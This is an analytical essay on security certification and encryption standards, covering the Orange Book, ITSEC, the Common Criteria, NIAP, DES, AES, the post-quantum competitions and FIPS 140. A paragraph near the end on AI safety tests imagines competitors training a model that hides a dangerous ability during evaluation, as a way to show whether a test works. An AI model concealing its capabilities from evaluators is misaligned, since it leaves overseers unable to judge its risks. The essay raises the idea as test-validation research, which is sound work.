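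Because national criteria differed, Microsoft had Windows NT 4.0 evaluated twice. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* records that the British government announced an E3/F-C2 rating for it on 28 April 1999, and that Microsoft then took the same version through the American scheme for a C2 rating. For Windows 2000, a single Common Criteria certificate replaced both. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002), that evaluation took three years and cost millions of dollars. Microsoft's officials said it covered a wider range of uses than the older ones had.

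### Why manufacturers went to Europe

In *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations*, a 2000 conference paper, Smith counted 242 evaluations completed from 1984 to 1999. Because he used official lists from the United States, Britain and Australia, he may have missed some evaluations from continental Europe, though the lists also mentioned evaluations in Canada, France and Germany.

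In Smith's yearly breakdown, the Orange Book typically had about five evaluations a year, while ITSEC led in almost every year of the 1990s and made up 70% of the 1999 total. The Common Criteria's share was 25% in 1998 and either 17% or 19% in 1999 (the paper gives both figures). Lipner separately counted 76 Orange Book evaluations by the end of 1998. Together, the two sources suggest totals of around 80 for the Orange Book, 150 for ITSEC and about a dozen for the Common Criteria, but these are only rough estimates because the two lists were compiled differently.

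Most of the products that went through evaluation abroad could in principle have gone to the Americans, who had started first. Smith gives five reasons why manufacturers preferred ITSEC:

- They could have their existing features evaluated, and did not need to add any that the Orange Book prescribed.
- Commercial laboratories did the work. The American centre originally carried out every evaluation itself and had too few staff.
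- It was cheaper. One manufacturer put the cost of a B1 evaluation at $2.5 million, while the usual estimate for a comparable ITSEC evaluation was $1 million.
- The British government enforced its rule that departments buy evaluated security products. The American government did not.
- A new version of a product is easier to evaluate under the same criteria as the last one.

The cost comparison rests on one company's informal estimate, so the exact ratio is unreliable. ITSEC's popularity is also weaker evidence of good design because the British purchasing rule required companies to use it if they wanted to sell to British departments. Still, the use of commercial laboratories and the freedom to choose features were real advantages, and the Common Criteria adopted both.

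### What mutual recognition saved

Even with common criteria, a product may still need a second evaluation in another country. Straw pointed out in 1993 that British and German evaluators had already interpreted parts of ITSEC differently, so countries also needed a common evaluation method. He wanted countries to accept each other's certificates, not just each other's test results, because that avoids more duplicated work.

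In April 1996, NIST advised US federal agencies that products evaluated under ITSEC or the Canadian criteria were acceptable where they needed only basic assurance, at about the level of C2. On 5 October 1998, six of the seven organisations behind the Common Criteria signed an arrangement to recognise each other's certificates. The six represented Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States, which had two agencies in the project. The Dutch agency did not sign at that point. Australia and New Zealand joined soon afterwards, and by October 2002 fifteen countries accepted the certificates.

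A manufacturer selling in two of these countries no longer had to pay for a second evaluation, which cost about $1 million for a product at the level of Windows, and its engineers no longer had to spend time preparing for one. A single evaluation also addressed a concern the National Research Council had mentioned in 1991, that companies did not want to show details of their designs to several foreign governments' evaluators.

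Recognition also let manufacturers shop around. In late 1999, American laboratories' first quotes for a Common Criteria evaluation were two to three times as high as British ones. A company could now take the British offer and still sell to American agencies.

The total saving is hard to estimate. Recognition removed only second evaluations done for another country's buyers. Smith found that an average of 38% of each year's evaluations since 1987 were repeats, but that figure also includes evaluations of new versions of a product.

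### How the 1991 advice turned out

The National Research Council had recommended new American criteria that separated features from assurance more than the Orange Book did, and it named ITSEC as a reasonable example. It also wanted to keep the features of C2 or B1, because manufacturers had invested heavily in them. The Common Criteria did both, and the project's official brochure lists profiles that replicate C2 and B1 among the first written.

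The Council was also right about mutual recognition. It warned that countries could use evaluation criteria as trade barriers, and reported that NSA staff thought reciprocity might work up to about B1 but not above.

The Council's other proposals were less successful. It wanted a new organisation, the Information Security Foundation, to lead American work on international criteria, but NIST and the NSA kept that role. It also suggested a cheaper form of evaluation, in which independent experts would review a product's design before release and later assurance would come from audits, field experience and organised reports of faults. The Common Criteria kept the full laboratory evaluation. Microsoft spent three years on the evaluation of Windows 2000, which suggests that the Council had reason to want a simpler process.

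### Did the national schemes help or delay agreement?

The national schemes helped a good deal with drafting the international standard. ISO's working group started in 1990 but made little progress until the national agencies supplied drafts. Participants in the 1993 workshop remarked that ISO usually worked on documents submitted by others and seldom wrote its own. The national schemes also provided practical experience. By applying ITSEC to real products, British and German evaluators uncovered disagreements that a committee would have had trouble predicting.

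Some of the useful material had not been through such a test. The protection profile came from the Federal Criteria, which nobody had used to evaluate anything, but a few months of public criticism had been enough to show that people wanted the profile.

The delay came mostly from governments and companies wanting to protect their investments. Overbeek names compatibility with all the source criteria as a primary goal of the project, so the board had to accommodate every country's concepts. Even the Americans could not easily agree whether a profile in the Federal Criteria was equivalent to B1. German rules required particular criteria by name. Manufacturers with an ITSEC certificate had good reason to renew it, which helps explain why the Common Criteria's share fell in 1999, the year they became an international standard.

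On balance, the national schemes probably led to agreement sooner. If the Europeans had waited for ISO in 1989, they would have had no criteria for years, and ISO would have had much less to work with. The avoidable delay came from 1990 to 1993, when the Europeans were finishing ITSEC and the North Americans were drafting two more sets of criteria. If the United States had joined the European effort in 1990, or at least evaluated European products, the partners might have had a common text two or three years earlier.

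How firmly each country had committed to its criteria also mattered. NIST and the NSA gave up the Federal Criteria within five months because no agency had to follow them and no manufacturer had built a product to meet them. ITSEC's two-year provisional period ended in June 1993, the month the joint project began, so its owners were due to reconsider the text anyway. The Orange Book was an official Defense Department standard that manufacturers had been building products to meet for a decade, and American evaluators kept using it until the end of the 1990s.

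## The Common Criteria after agreement: why revision was hard

After the Common Criteria became an international standard, American policy gave manufacturers a strong reason to use them. From July 2002, with some exceptions, agencies could buy commercial security products for national security systems only if they had passed an evaluation. The number of products under evaluation in the United States rose from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in February 2006.

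### What GAO found in 2006

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which NIST and the NSA founded in 1997, runs the American scheme. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed it in *Information Assurance* (March 2006), which drew on a survey of 24 agencies. Of the 18 that had bought evaluated products, 15 saw some benefit, most often help in deciding what to buy. But ten had trouble getting what they needed. All ten said the products on NIAP's list weren't the current versions, and seven said the list lacked products they needed.

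The products were out of date because evaluations were slow. GAO gave the cost and duration of EAL2 to EAL4 evaluations only in bar charts, with scales that end at $350,000 and 25 months. Shostack + Friends (2004), a security blog, quoted ranges that the American scheme had given in October 2004, based on what laboratories told it. An EAL2 evaluation, the usual kind for a firewall or router, cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months. An EAL4 evaluation, the usual kind for an operating system, cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years.

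Those times probably leave out much of the preparation. Laboratory officials told GAO that manufacturers needed about six months on average to write the required documents before testing could begin. Manufacturers and laboratories disagreed about how long an evaluation took because only manufacturers counted those months. A Cisco manager, quoted in FCW's *GAO* (2006), said the process should take six months at most but commonly took 10 to 18, and that products could be obsolete by the end.

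Some evaluations took far longer than four to six months. NIAP's January 2009 list, *Products and Protection Profiles in Evaluation*, includes an EAL2 evaluation of a collaboration program. The evaluation had begun in June 2005 and was already past its latest estimated completion date of August 2008. This case is extreme, since a list of unfinished evaluations naturally contains the slowest ones.

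GAO's most serious finding was that nobody had measured whether the evaluations worked. NIAP officials said evaluators found flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven manufacturers GAO visited said evaluations had improved how they developed products. But NIAP had no data on flaws and fixes, because the laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with the manufacturers who paid them. A product could also pass with a flaw unfixed if the manufacturer removed the faulty feature from the evaluation.

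The scheme's numbers were hard to reconcile. In 2004 Shostack + Friends summed up the official figures as a 30% chance of finding a flaw, and two years later officials told GAO that nearly all products had flaws. Perhaps the two figures count different kinds of flaws, but outsiders couldn't check this without records.

Even some critics thought evaluation did some good. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that it was no worse than any other inspection process but was "not cost-effective". Jackson's *The Common Criteria* (2007) quotes a manufacturer's engineer who accepted that the scheme produced more secure products but asked whether the improvement was worth a typical two years and $250,000. GAO recommended that NIAP consider collecting summary figures on flaws and fixes, and the Defense Department agreed. The scheme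 should have required these figures from the start, because both reformers and defenders had little evidence beyond anecdotes.

### A certificate for one version

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. The evaluators' test records apply only to the build they examined, because a later change to the code could break a protection they had checked. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) describes what happens after certification, drawing on work at an accredited American laboratory between 2019 and 2021.

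Suppose a manufacturer releases a security patch for a certified firewall. Customers must then choose between the certified version, which has a publicly known vulnerability, and the patched version, which no laboratory has evaluated. Most administrators should install the patch, but a buyer who insists on strict compliance is asking for the less secure version.

The schemes let a manufacturer describe a minor change and ask to have the certificate extended without repeating the whole evaluation. But attackers can exploit a new flaw well before a certification body has finished this paperwork. Encryption modules validated under FIPS 140 have the same problem. Customers also change settings themselves, for instance to let an old machine connect, and get no warning that they have left the certified configuration. Patel suggests building in a command that reports whether a device is still in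 that configuration. This wouldn't bring the certificate up to date, but it would be useful and inexpensive to add.

### Counting vulnerabilities in certified products

Seventeen years after GAO asked for data, *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) supplied some from public records. The researchers, at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, downloaded the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. Their software extracted product names, versions and assurance requirements from the accompanying documents, then matched the products to the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of publicly known security flaws. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% were correct.

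They found 3,114 vulnerabilities affecting 362 certified products, about 7% of the total. The true share is certainly higher, because the database doesn't contain every flaw. Smart card makers seldom report flaws there, so the researchers excluded smart cards from the rest of the analysis.

About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. This may mean that evaluators, who are supposed to search for known flaws, missed them, but some of these products may already have contained the patch, and the public documents often don't show whether they did. The other 59% became public after certification, so a search for known flaws could not have found them, and the certificate did not change when they were disclosed.

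A product's assurance level had almost no correlation with its number of vulnerabilities (a rank correlation of −0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1). The correlation with their average severity was −0.28, so products with higher levels tended to have less serious vulnerabilities. Janovsky and colleagues describe correlations of this size as strong, which seems overstated, since −0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rankings. The evaluation may not explain the lower severity either, because manufacturers who pay for a higher level may be more careful to begin with.

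GAO's question remains open because the study did not compare certified products with similar uncertified ones. It did find that certified products have much the same kinds of programming errors as open-source software.

The researchers also read 25 updates to certificates, all issued after a vulnerability had appeared in the certified product. One update, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Another changed only the manual, to ensure that a vulnerable feature stayed switched off. Several declared a flaw to be outside the evaluated part of the product and gave the reasons only in a confidential document. Manufacturers were keeping certificates valid in ways that did little for the customer.

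### The United States leaves the old method

Under the original system, a manufacturer could write its own security target and choose an assurance level. The American scheme dropped the assurance levels and required every product of a given type to match the same protection profile, with no requirements added or left out. Evaluators call this exact conformance. The profile also prescribes the tests.

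The clearest break came on 17 March 2014, when, according to Lipner, NIAP stated that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. From then on, it would test only specific features, in tightly defined ways. The Orange Book had been written for broad evaluations of operating systems, and Microsoft had spent three years on one for Windows 2000.

American officials were willing to drop their own profiles too. The NSA withdrew one for separation kernels, small programs that keep other programs on the same machine isolated from one another. The profile was meant for high-security systems, but the agency had found that it was too costly and complex to apply to ordinary commercial computers, and that the assurance was too hard to maintain.

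The narrower profiles were much easier to revise. NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) lists a major revision in August 2015 and further versions in 2016, 2018, 2019 and 2022. Between versions, NIAP issues interpretations called Technical Decisions. It incorporated several of them into the 2018 version, which the Orange Book's managers never did with their own rulings.

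A narrow profile has to suit every product of its type, so its writers favour tests that all of those products can undergo, and it can miss what a particular product is mainly for. According to *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, a guide from the laboratory atsec, NIAP changed its rules in February 2025 so that a profile must cover a product's core functionality, defined as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". The change suggests that some earlier evaluations had not covered core functionality.

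### The other countries follow part of the way

The other members had already begun moving in the same direction. In September 2012, a majority of them backed a plan to replace assurance levels with profiles written jointly by international expert groups. A new recognition arrangement followed in July 2014, four months after the American statement on operating systems. Under the old arrangement, members recognised certificates up to EAL4. They now recognise evaluations against a jointly written profile, and other evaluations only up to EAL2, optionally with flaw remediation.

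The standard itself took longer to revise, with the new edition appearing in 2022, eight years after the new arrangement. According to Patel, it added exact conformance and a new part on how to specify an evaluator's tests. American laboratories were already working this way, so the international standard adopted a practice that one country had tried first. Laboratories were still moving to the new edition in 2026.

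Much of the world still uses assurance levels. European countries have long recognised higher levels among themselves, and in 2024 the European Commission adopted the EUCC, a certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, to replace EU countries' national schemes. Levels let a manufacturer pay for deeper scrutiny, but manufacturers may have made quite different claims about two products at the same level. Under exact conformance, the American approach, buyers can compare two firewalls because both have passed the same tests. A buyer of passport chips could reasonably prefer the European approach, while an agency buying hundreds of routers could prefer the American one.

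The United States could move first because the Common Criteria separate the common catalogue of requirements from the profiles. NIAP rewrote its profiles without asking other countries to vote, and it kept the catalogue and its membership of the arrangement. Changing what all members would recognise was harder, since manufacturers already held certificates at the old levels and laboratories charged more for higher levels. Members also had no data showing how many flaws EAL4 prevented, which probably made it harder still to agree on whether to keep or abandon it.

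### Do shared certificates still avoid duplicate testing?

Defenders of the Common Criteria can accept most of these complaints and reply that one slow evaluation is still better than repeating it in several countries. GAO listed avoiding this repetition among the scheme's benefits. In February 2006, 22 countries accepted the certificates. American agencies could choose from 247 products on the international list, compared with 127 on NIAP's own.

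A manufacturer selling in several countries with their own schemes saved at least $300,000, at the prices quoted in 2004, for each EAL4 evaluation it avoided. But only nine of the 22 members issued certificates. The other 13 had no scheme under which to repeat an evaluation, so the agreement did not reduce duplicate testing for them, though it gave them valuable access to other countries' test results.

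The 2014 arrangement also reduced the value of recognition. If a European laboratory certifies a product at EAL4, other members have to recognise the result only up to EAL2, and American buyers for national security systems want conformity with a NIAP-approved profile. The manufacturer may therefore need a second evaluation. A jointly written profile solves this for products that have one, such as network devices.

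Mutual recognition does not remove the need to re-evaluate new versions of a product. If the product changes every few months, these repeated evaluations may well cost more than duplicate tests abroad did.

Countries that rely on one evaluation also share its mistakes. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a software library on Infineon's security chips that let attackers work out secret keys. The chips had been certified at high assurance levels. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to those 16, though a reference doesn't prove that a product was vulnerable. Estonia's identity cards used the same library. A warning circulated to EU governments in June named two other products, and Estonia didn't learn that its own cards were affected until September, shortly before an election with electronic voting. The case shows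 that countries sharing certificates need a reliable way to trace and report faults, which they lacked. It is weak evidence for duplicate testing, because a second laboratory might also have missed the flaw.

The defenders are right about the cost of selling across borders, especially before 2014. But their argument doesn't justify the depth or price of the evaluation, because a cheaper shared test would have avoided duplicate evaluations just as well.

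### Nine kinds of failure, and the problem of AI components

Patel's paper sorts the ways in which evaluations go wrong into nine classes, following the order in which the work happens.

| Stage | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Setting the scope | The manufacturer leaves out features that customers rely on |
| Choosing a profile | The profile requires a device to store its own logs, and it can't |
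| Checking claims | The documents list twelve encryption options and the device offers nine |
| Recording evidence | Nobody can link the version number in the documents to the software in the laboratory |
| Cryptography | The certificate for an algorithm applies to a different processor |
| Testing features | Evaluators cover the functions that are easy to reach better than the rest |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | Evaluators search for known flaws and assume an attacker with basic abilities |
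| Writing instructions | A customer who follows the manual doesn't reach the certified configuration |
| After certification | Patches and new settings take the product out of its certified state |

Patel drew on the standard itself, published certification documents and his own experience. He makes no claim about how common each failure is, and his first-hand knowledge comes from a single laboratory. He attributes seven of the classes of failure to decisions that manufacturers could make differently, for example by comparing the product with the profile before signing a contract. Only the search for vulnerabilities and the drift after certification come from the evaluation model.

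This division slightly understates how much of the difficulty came from the criteria themselves. Under cryptography, Patel describes a test of random-number generators that requires more raw data than some small devices can store, so evaluators have to write scripts to move the data off in pieces. A manufacturer could make that easier, but the people who wrote the requirement could also have checked it against real hardware.

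AI components are even harder to certify under the Common Criteria. A protection profile works because its writers can list what a product must do and evaluators can check each item. An AI component's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and nobody can list everything it will do. Retraining changes the weights, which creates a new version that the old certificate doesn't cover. Testers have to search for the component's typical failures, such as mistakes on inputs designed to fool it. Patel says it isn't clear what a requirement for even a simple classifier should state, or how a laboratory would test it.

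For software that changes every week, he suggests that a scheme could either certify the process that produces new versions and spot-check some of them, or certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. Both approaches would give up part of what a certificate now guarantees, and no scheme has yet made either work.

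## US encryption standards: DES, AES and the post-quantum competition

In 1972 the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, began looking for a cipher that government agencies and businesses could use. A cipher scrambles data with a secret key, so that only people with the key can read it. The Bureau and its successor have since run several similar searches. Each time they had to decide how long to let outsiders attack the candidates before fixing one as the national standard.

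### One acceptable entry

In the early 1970s, few people outside the armed forces and intelligence agencies knew much about ciphers. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, an official history by William Burr, the National Bureau of Standards first called for designs in May 1973 but received none that met its criteria. IBM submitted a design after a second call in August 1974. The Bureau published the full specification in March 1975, asked for comments and held two public workshops in 1976. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) took effect in July 1977.

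The Bureau required a cipher whose security depended only on the key, so that it could safely publish everything else, whereas military organisations kept their ciphers secret. But it did not publish the reasons behind the design. The NSA had evaluated IBM's cipher and recommended several changes, and IBM altered the S-boxes, the substitution tables central to DES. At one of the workshops Walter Tuchman, the cipher's main designer, said he had changed the tables to meet a security requirement that was new to him. Some critics suspected the NSA of weakening the tables, or of adding a trap door that would let it read messages without the key. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated such allegations and published an unclassified summary, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, but kept the full study classified.

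The critics were almost certainly wrong about the tables. IBM's designers knew of a technique, now called differential cryptanalysis, that academic researchers had not yet discovered, and they built DES to resist it. By the time they published their reasons in the 1990s, outsiders had found the technique themselves. But to recover a DES key with it, an attacker needed the target to encrypt about 140 trillion blocks of text of the attacker's choosing, which made the attack impractical. DES was under suspicion for nearly two decades because the reasons for a sound decision were kept secret.

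### The 56-bit key

The critics were right that the DES key was too short. Diffie and Hellman (1977) argued in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* that somebody could build a machine to try every possible key, and that its cost would fall quickly as electronics improved. The Bureau replied that DES was adequate for its expected life and that it would review the standard every five years. The critics objected that some data would stay sensitive for longer than five years, and that DES would be very hard to change once it was widely used.

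A 56-bit key is a string of 56 zeros and ones, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent about $130,000 on a machine that could test roughly 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key takes a little over nine days, and an attacker will find the right one in about four and a half days on average.

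Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so if computers double in speed every two years, a key loses about one bit of strength in that time. On that assumption, a key of 66 or 67 bits would have been as hard to search in 1998 as a 56-bit key was in 1977. This trend was plain from the start, although nobody could have predicted the exact year in which a cheap machine would break DES.

NIST completed the promised reviews in 1983, 1987 and 1993, and reaffirmed the algorithm unchanged each time. Its original estimated useful life of 15 years had run out in 1992. At the 1993 review, NIST acknowledged the worry about the key and said it would consider stronger alternatives at the next review, in 1998. NIST had to review DES regularly but was not required to have a replacement ready.

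NIST had a fallback in Triple DES, which runs the cipher three times with two or three different keys. The Bureau had known since the 1970s that this was possible, but NIST did not tell agencies they could use it until 1997. A revision that took effect in March 2000 made Triple DES the preferred cipher, according to NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999). Its slower speed was a fair reason not to require it in 1983, but did not justify leaving it out of the standard for another 17 years, since agencies with very sensitive data could have started buying equipment for it.

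In the 1999 notice, NIST told agencies that still needed ordinary DES to buy Triple DES products where feasible and run them with three identical keys. The middle step of Triple DES runs the cipher backwards, so when the keys are identical, the first two steps cancel out and the result is ordinary DES. Agencies could then keep communicating with old machines and switch to the stronger cipher later by changing the keys.

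Even so, NIST did not withdraw DES until 19 May 2005, nearly seven years after the Foundation's machine. It ended its approval of Triple DES only on 1 January 2024, as Mondaq reported.

### Fifteen candidates for a successor

By the time NIST looked for a new cipher in 1997, it had far more experts to call on, largely because a generation of academic cryptographers had learned their trade by trying to break DES. NIST's open call for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) drew 21 submissions, of which 15 met its initial criteria. Researchers around the world, including the rival designers, spent two years attacking them. NIST named five finalists in August 1999 and chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in October 2000. It published the standard in 2001.

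The AES competition didn't obviously produce a cleverer design than the one IBM and the NSA had developed in secret. Both DES and AES have held up well against mathematical attack. NIST itself required the longer key, of at least 128 bits, and the Bureau could have done the same in 1974. A machine as fast as the one that broke DES would need about 10^20 years to try every 128-bit key.

The competition gave NIST a choice of designs and a result that others could trust. In 1974 it had only one acceptable entry, so it could hardly threaten to pick another if IBM kept its reasoning secret. In 2000 it could compare five strong designs, and each team had an interest in finding faults in the other four. Burr, writing for NIST before it announced the winner, thought that this open approach "virtually precludes suspicion of secret trap doors". Other American designs later met that suspicion, but it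 would have been hard to accuse the NSA of planting a weakness in the winning cipher, which two Belgians had designed and explained in public.

Other countries adopted AES without the years of negotiation that the Common Criteria had needed. ISO and IEC included it in their block cipher standard, ISO/IEC 18033-3, in 2005, and it is now the most widely used block cipher. It helped that every correct implementation of AES produces the same output from the same key and text, so nobody needed an official ruling on what the standard meant. Manufacturers had needed such a ruling for the term "named objects" in the Orange Book.

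The open competition for AES took about four years from the first call to the finished standard, roughly as long as DES. NIST could wait that long because Triple DES was available in the meantime.

### Candidates that failed before anyone relied on them

AES works only if both parties already have the same key. To agree on a key over the internet, or to sign a document digitally, people use public-key cryptography, mainly RSA and elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break both. In 2016 NIST began a competition for replacements that would run on ordinary computers but resist attacks by quantum ones.

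The mathematics was newer than that behind AES, and NIST put the candidates through several rounds of public attack. In February 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could recover a secret key for Rainbow, a digital-signature finalist, in a weekend. That summer two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate for establishing shared keys, in about an hour. NIST had moved SIKE into a fourth round only weeks earlier.

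NIST released its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, eight years after it began work on them, according to *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a page from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The third, a slower signature scheme, uses different mathematics, so users have a fallback if the lattice-based schemes are broken.

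NIST put out another call for signature schemes in 2022 because it wanted more variety. One of the entries, HAWK, was also based on lattices and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a serious weakness in it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but they hadn't known whether an attacker could find one in this lattice.

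For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell by a factor of 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its original strength, which would have removed much of its appeal. The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not a specialist in lattice cryptography and mostly gave advice on organising the work.

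The Hacker News (2026) credits HAWK's designers with helping to verify the attack, and they withdrew the scheme within days of the attack's publication. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a post for the security company Entrust, called this encouraging because the evaluation process had worked. He is right that the failure did almost no harm, since nobody was using HAWK. But two years of human review had missed the flaw, and NIST relied on the same kind of review when it approved ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The number of years a candidate has survived is now weaker evidence of its strength than it used to be. It would be more useful to know how much human and machine effort has gone into attacking it.

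### What eight years of testing cost

If NIST had approved SIKE in 2021, people who replaced RSA with it would have become less safe. SIKE could be broken on a laptop, while breaking RSA at normal key sizes was thought to require a quantum computer that nobody had built. The best argument for a long trial is that a premature standard can be worse than the one it replaces.

But delay also does harm, some of it permanent. The NSA warned in December 2026 that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later (reproduced in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Each year NIST spent on testing added a year of traffic that adversaries may have stored. Suppose a diplomat sent a message in 2018 that has to stay secret until 2043, and a foreign agency recorded it. The standards NIST published in 2024 cannot protect that message. If the agency gets a working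 attack in 2035, it can read the message eight years too early.

Replacing a signature scheme is less urgent than replacing an encryption scheme. An attacker who wants to forge a signature on a software update in 2035 needs a working attack in 2035, and users can stop accepting the old scheme before then. NIST therefore had more reason to hurry with ML-KEM than with ML-DSA, and it makes sense that the competition it has kept running since 2022 is for signatures.

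A hybrid combines an old scheme with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. People can therefore start using the new scheme before they fully trust it, although hybrids need more computation and longer messages. Someone who combined SIKE with elliptic curves in 2021 would have been no worse off after SIKE was broken than before adopting it. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST's final transition report of October 2026 confirmed a way for products with hybrid key exchange to pass FIPS 140.

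### Two discoveries in one week

Attacks on the post-quantum standards continued after they were frozen. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose cryptographers Anthropic had briefed two weeks earlier, assessed the algorithm in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

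The new algorithm is currently far worse than existing attacks on the standards. Using it against even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, whereas trying every DES key takes 2^56 operations. Cryptographers were worried about how the number of operations grows. The lattices consist of *k* building blocks, each of size *n*. If *k* stays fixed and *n* increases, the number of operations grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, which is much slower growth than anyone had expected. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead reach higher security levels by keeping *n* at 256 and increasing *k*, and the number of operations still rises steeply with *k*.

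Anthropic nevertheless said the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards (Reuters, quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards in practice. It still advised people to keep moving to the standards, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography with far less effort.

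A more urgent reason to move came a few days later. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect the post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer quoted by Tsai, had already inferred from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than thought, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. He was guessing, but with good grounds, since the NSA is unlikely to have issued such an urgent warning about something obscure.

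DES became weak because computers got faster, and people could see that coming for twenty years. A sunset date suits that kind of decline. It suits the weaknesses discovered in 2026 less well, because they had been there all along and no schedule of reviews would have predicted when somebody would find them.

The American government had planned to complete the federal transition to post-quantum encryption by 2035, but an executive order earlier in 2026 brought the deadline forward to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). After their discoveries, Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadlines from several years away to the first half of 2027. They could do this because NIST had already published standards to move to. If NIST had still been choosing between candidates, the companies would have had to pick one themselves or keep using cryptography they knew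 to be weak.

How quickly anyone else can follow depends on how they built their systems. A company that keeps a list of where it uses each algorithm, and can change algorithms through a software update, might switch in months. One whose algorithm is built into the chips of a hundred thousand electricity meters has to send people to replace them. The NSA told organisations to list their public-key algorithms and decide what to do about equipment they can't update. CIRG gave similar advice to designers, and asked NIST to standardise more schemes based on different mathematics, even if less efficient.

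Being able to switch ciphers also creates a risk, because an attacker may trick two machines into using the weakest one they both support. A system should therefore make it easy both to add a new algorithm and to turn off an old one permanently, a step that took NIST nearly seven years with DES.

### Why AI tests are harder to settle this way

An open competition works well for cryptographic algorithms because everyone can agree on which ones have failed. If somebody thinks they have broken a signature scheme, others can test the claim by generating a new key, sharing the public part and seeing whether the attacker can forge a signature. Anthropic could run its attack on HAWK from start to finish, so checking it was fairly easy.

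Some results in cryptography are less clear. The same Anthropic model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES that uses seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it would need 2^105 encrypted texts, so nobody can run it. The model found it in a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The lattice result is even harder to interpret because cryptographers accept the attack but don't yet know what it means for the standards. In both cases, the remaining questions are mathematical, and more work should answer them.

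More work may not answer some questions about AI tests. Suppose a model passes a test for dangerous biological knowledge and a user later gets dangerous help from it. The test may have been bad, the user may have found an unusual way of asking, or the threshold may have allowed for a small risk of this happening. Experts could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the test had failed. AI tests also lack an exact specification like the one that makes every correct implementation of AES produce identical outputs from the same inputs. Two laboratories can give the same model the same test and get different scores because they allowed it different tools or a different number of attempts.

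Unlike AES, which anyone may study for 25 years without making it weaker, a safety test can also become less reliable once it is published, because its questions can end up in a model's training data. A government could still publish its testing method, keep the questions secret, and invite people to defeat the test. Competitors might, for example, train a model that hides a dangerous ability during the test. If the model passed, everyone could agree that the test had missed something. This would be the closest equivalent to breaking a cipher, but it would only work for abilities that the organisers already knew how to recognise. A test that no competitor defeated might still miss a danger that nobody had thought to build into a model.

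## FIPS 140: a national standard that waited for its international version

A cipher such as AES is a mathematical procedure, and a product that implements it badly can leak the key however strong the cipher is. FIPS 140 is the American standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of products that create and store keys and encrypt data. A module may be a software library, a chip inside a phone, or a hardware security module, which is a protected device that holds the keys of a bank or a government.

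NIST published the second version of the standard in 2001 and the third in 2019. The third version refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, for most of its requirements. ISO and IEC had based that standard on the earlier American versions.

### What the standard tests and who has to use it

FIPS 140 sets four levels of security in each of 11 areas, such as physical protection and the tests a module runs on itself. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* summarises the levels. At level 1, a module must use approved algorithms but needs no physical protection, so an ordinary software library can qualify. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering, and a check on the user's role. Level 3 requires the module to resist tampering and to identify individual users. Level 4 offers the highest assurance. The 1994 version was meant for data ranging from low-value administrative data to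 data that protects lives, and for places ranging from a guarded building to one with no protection.

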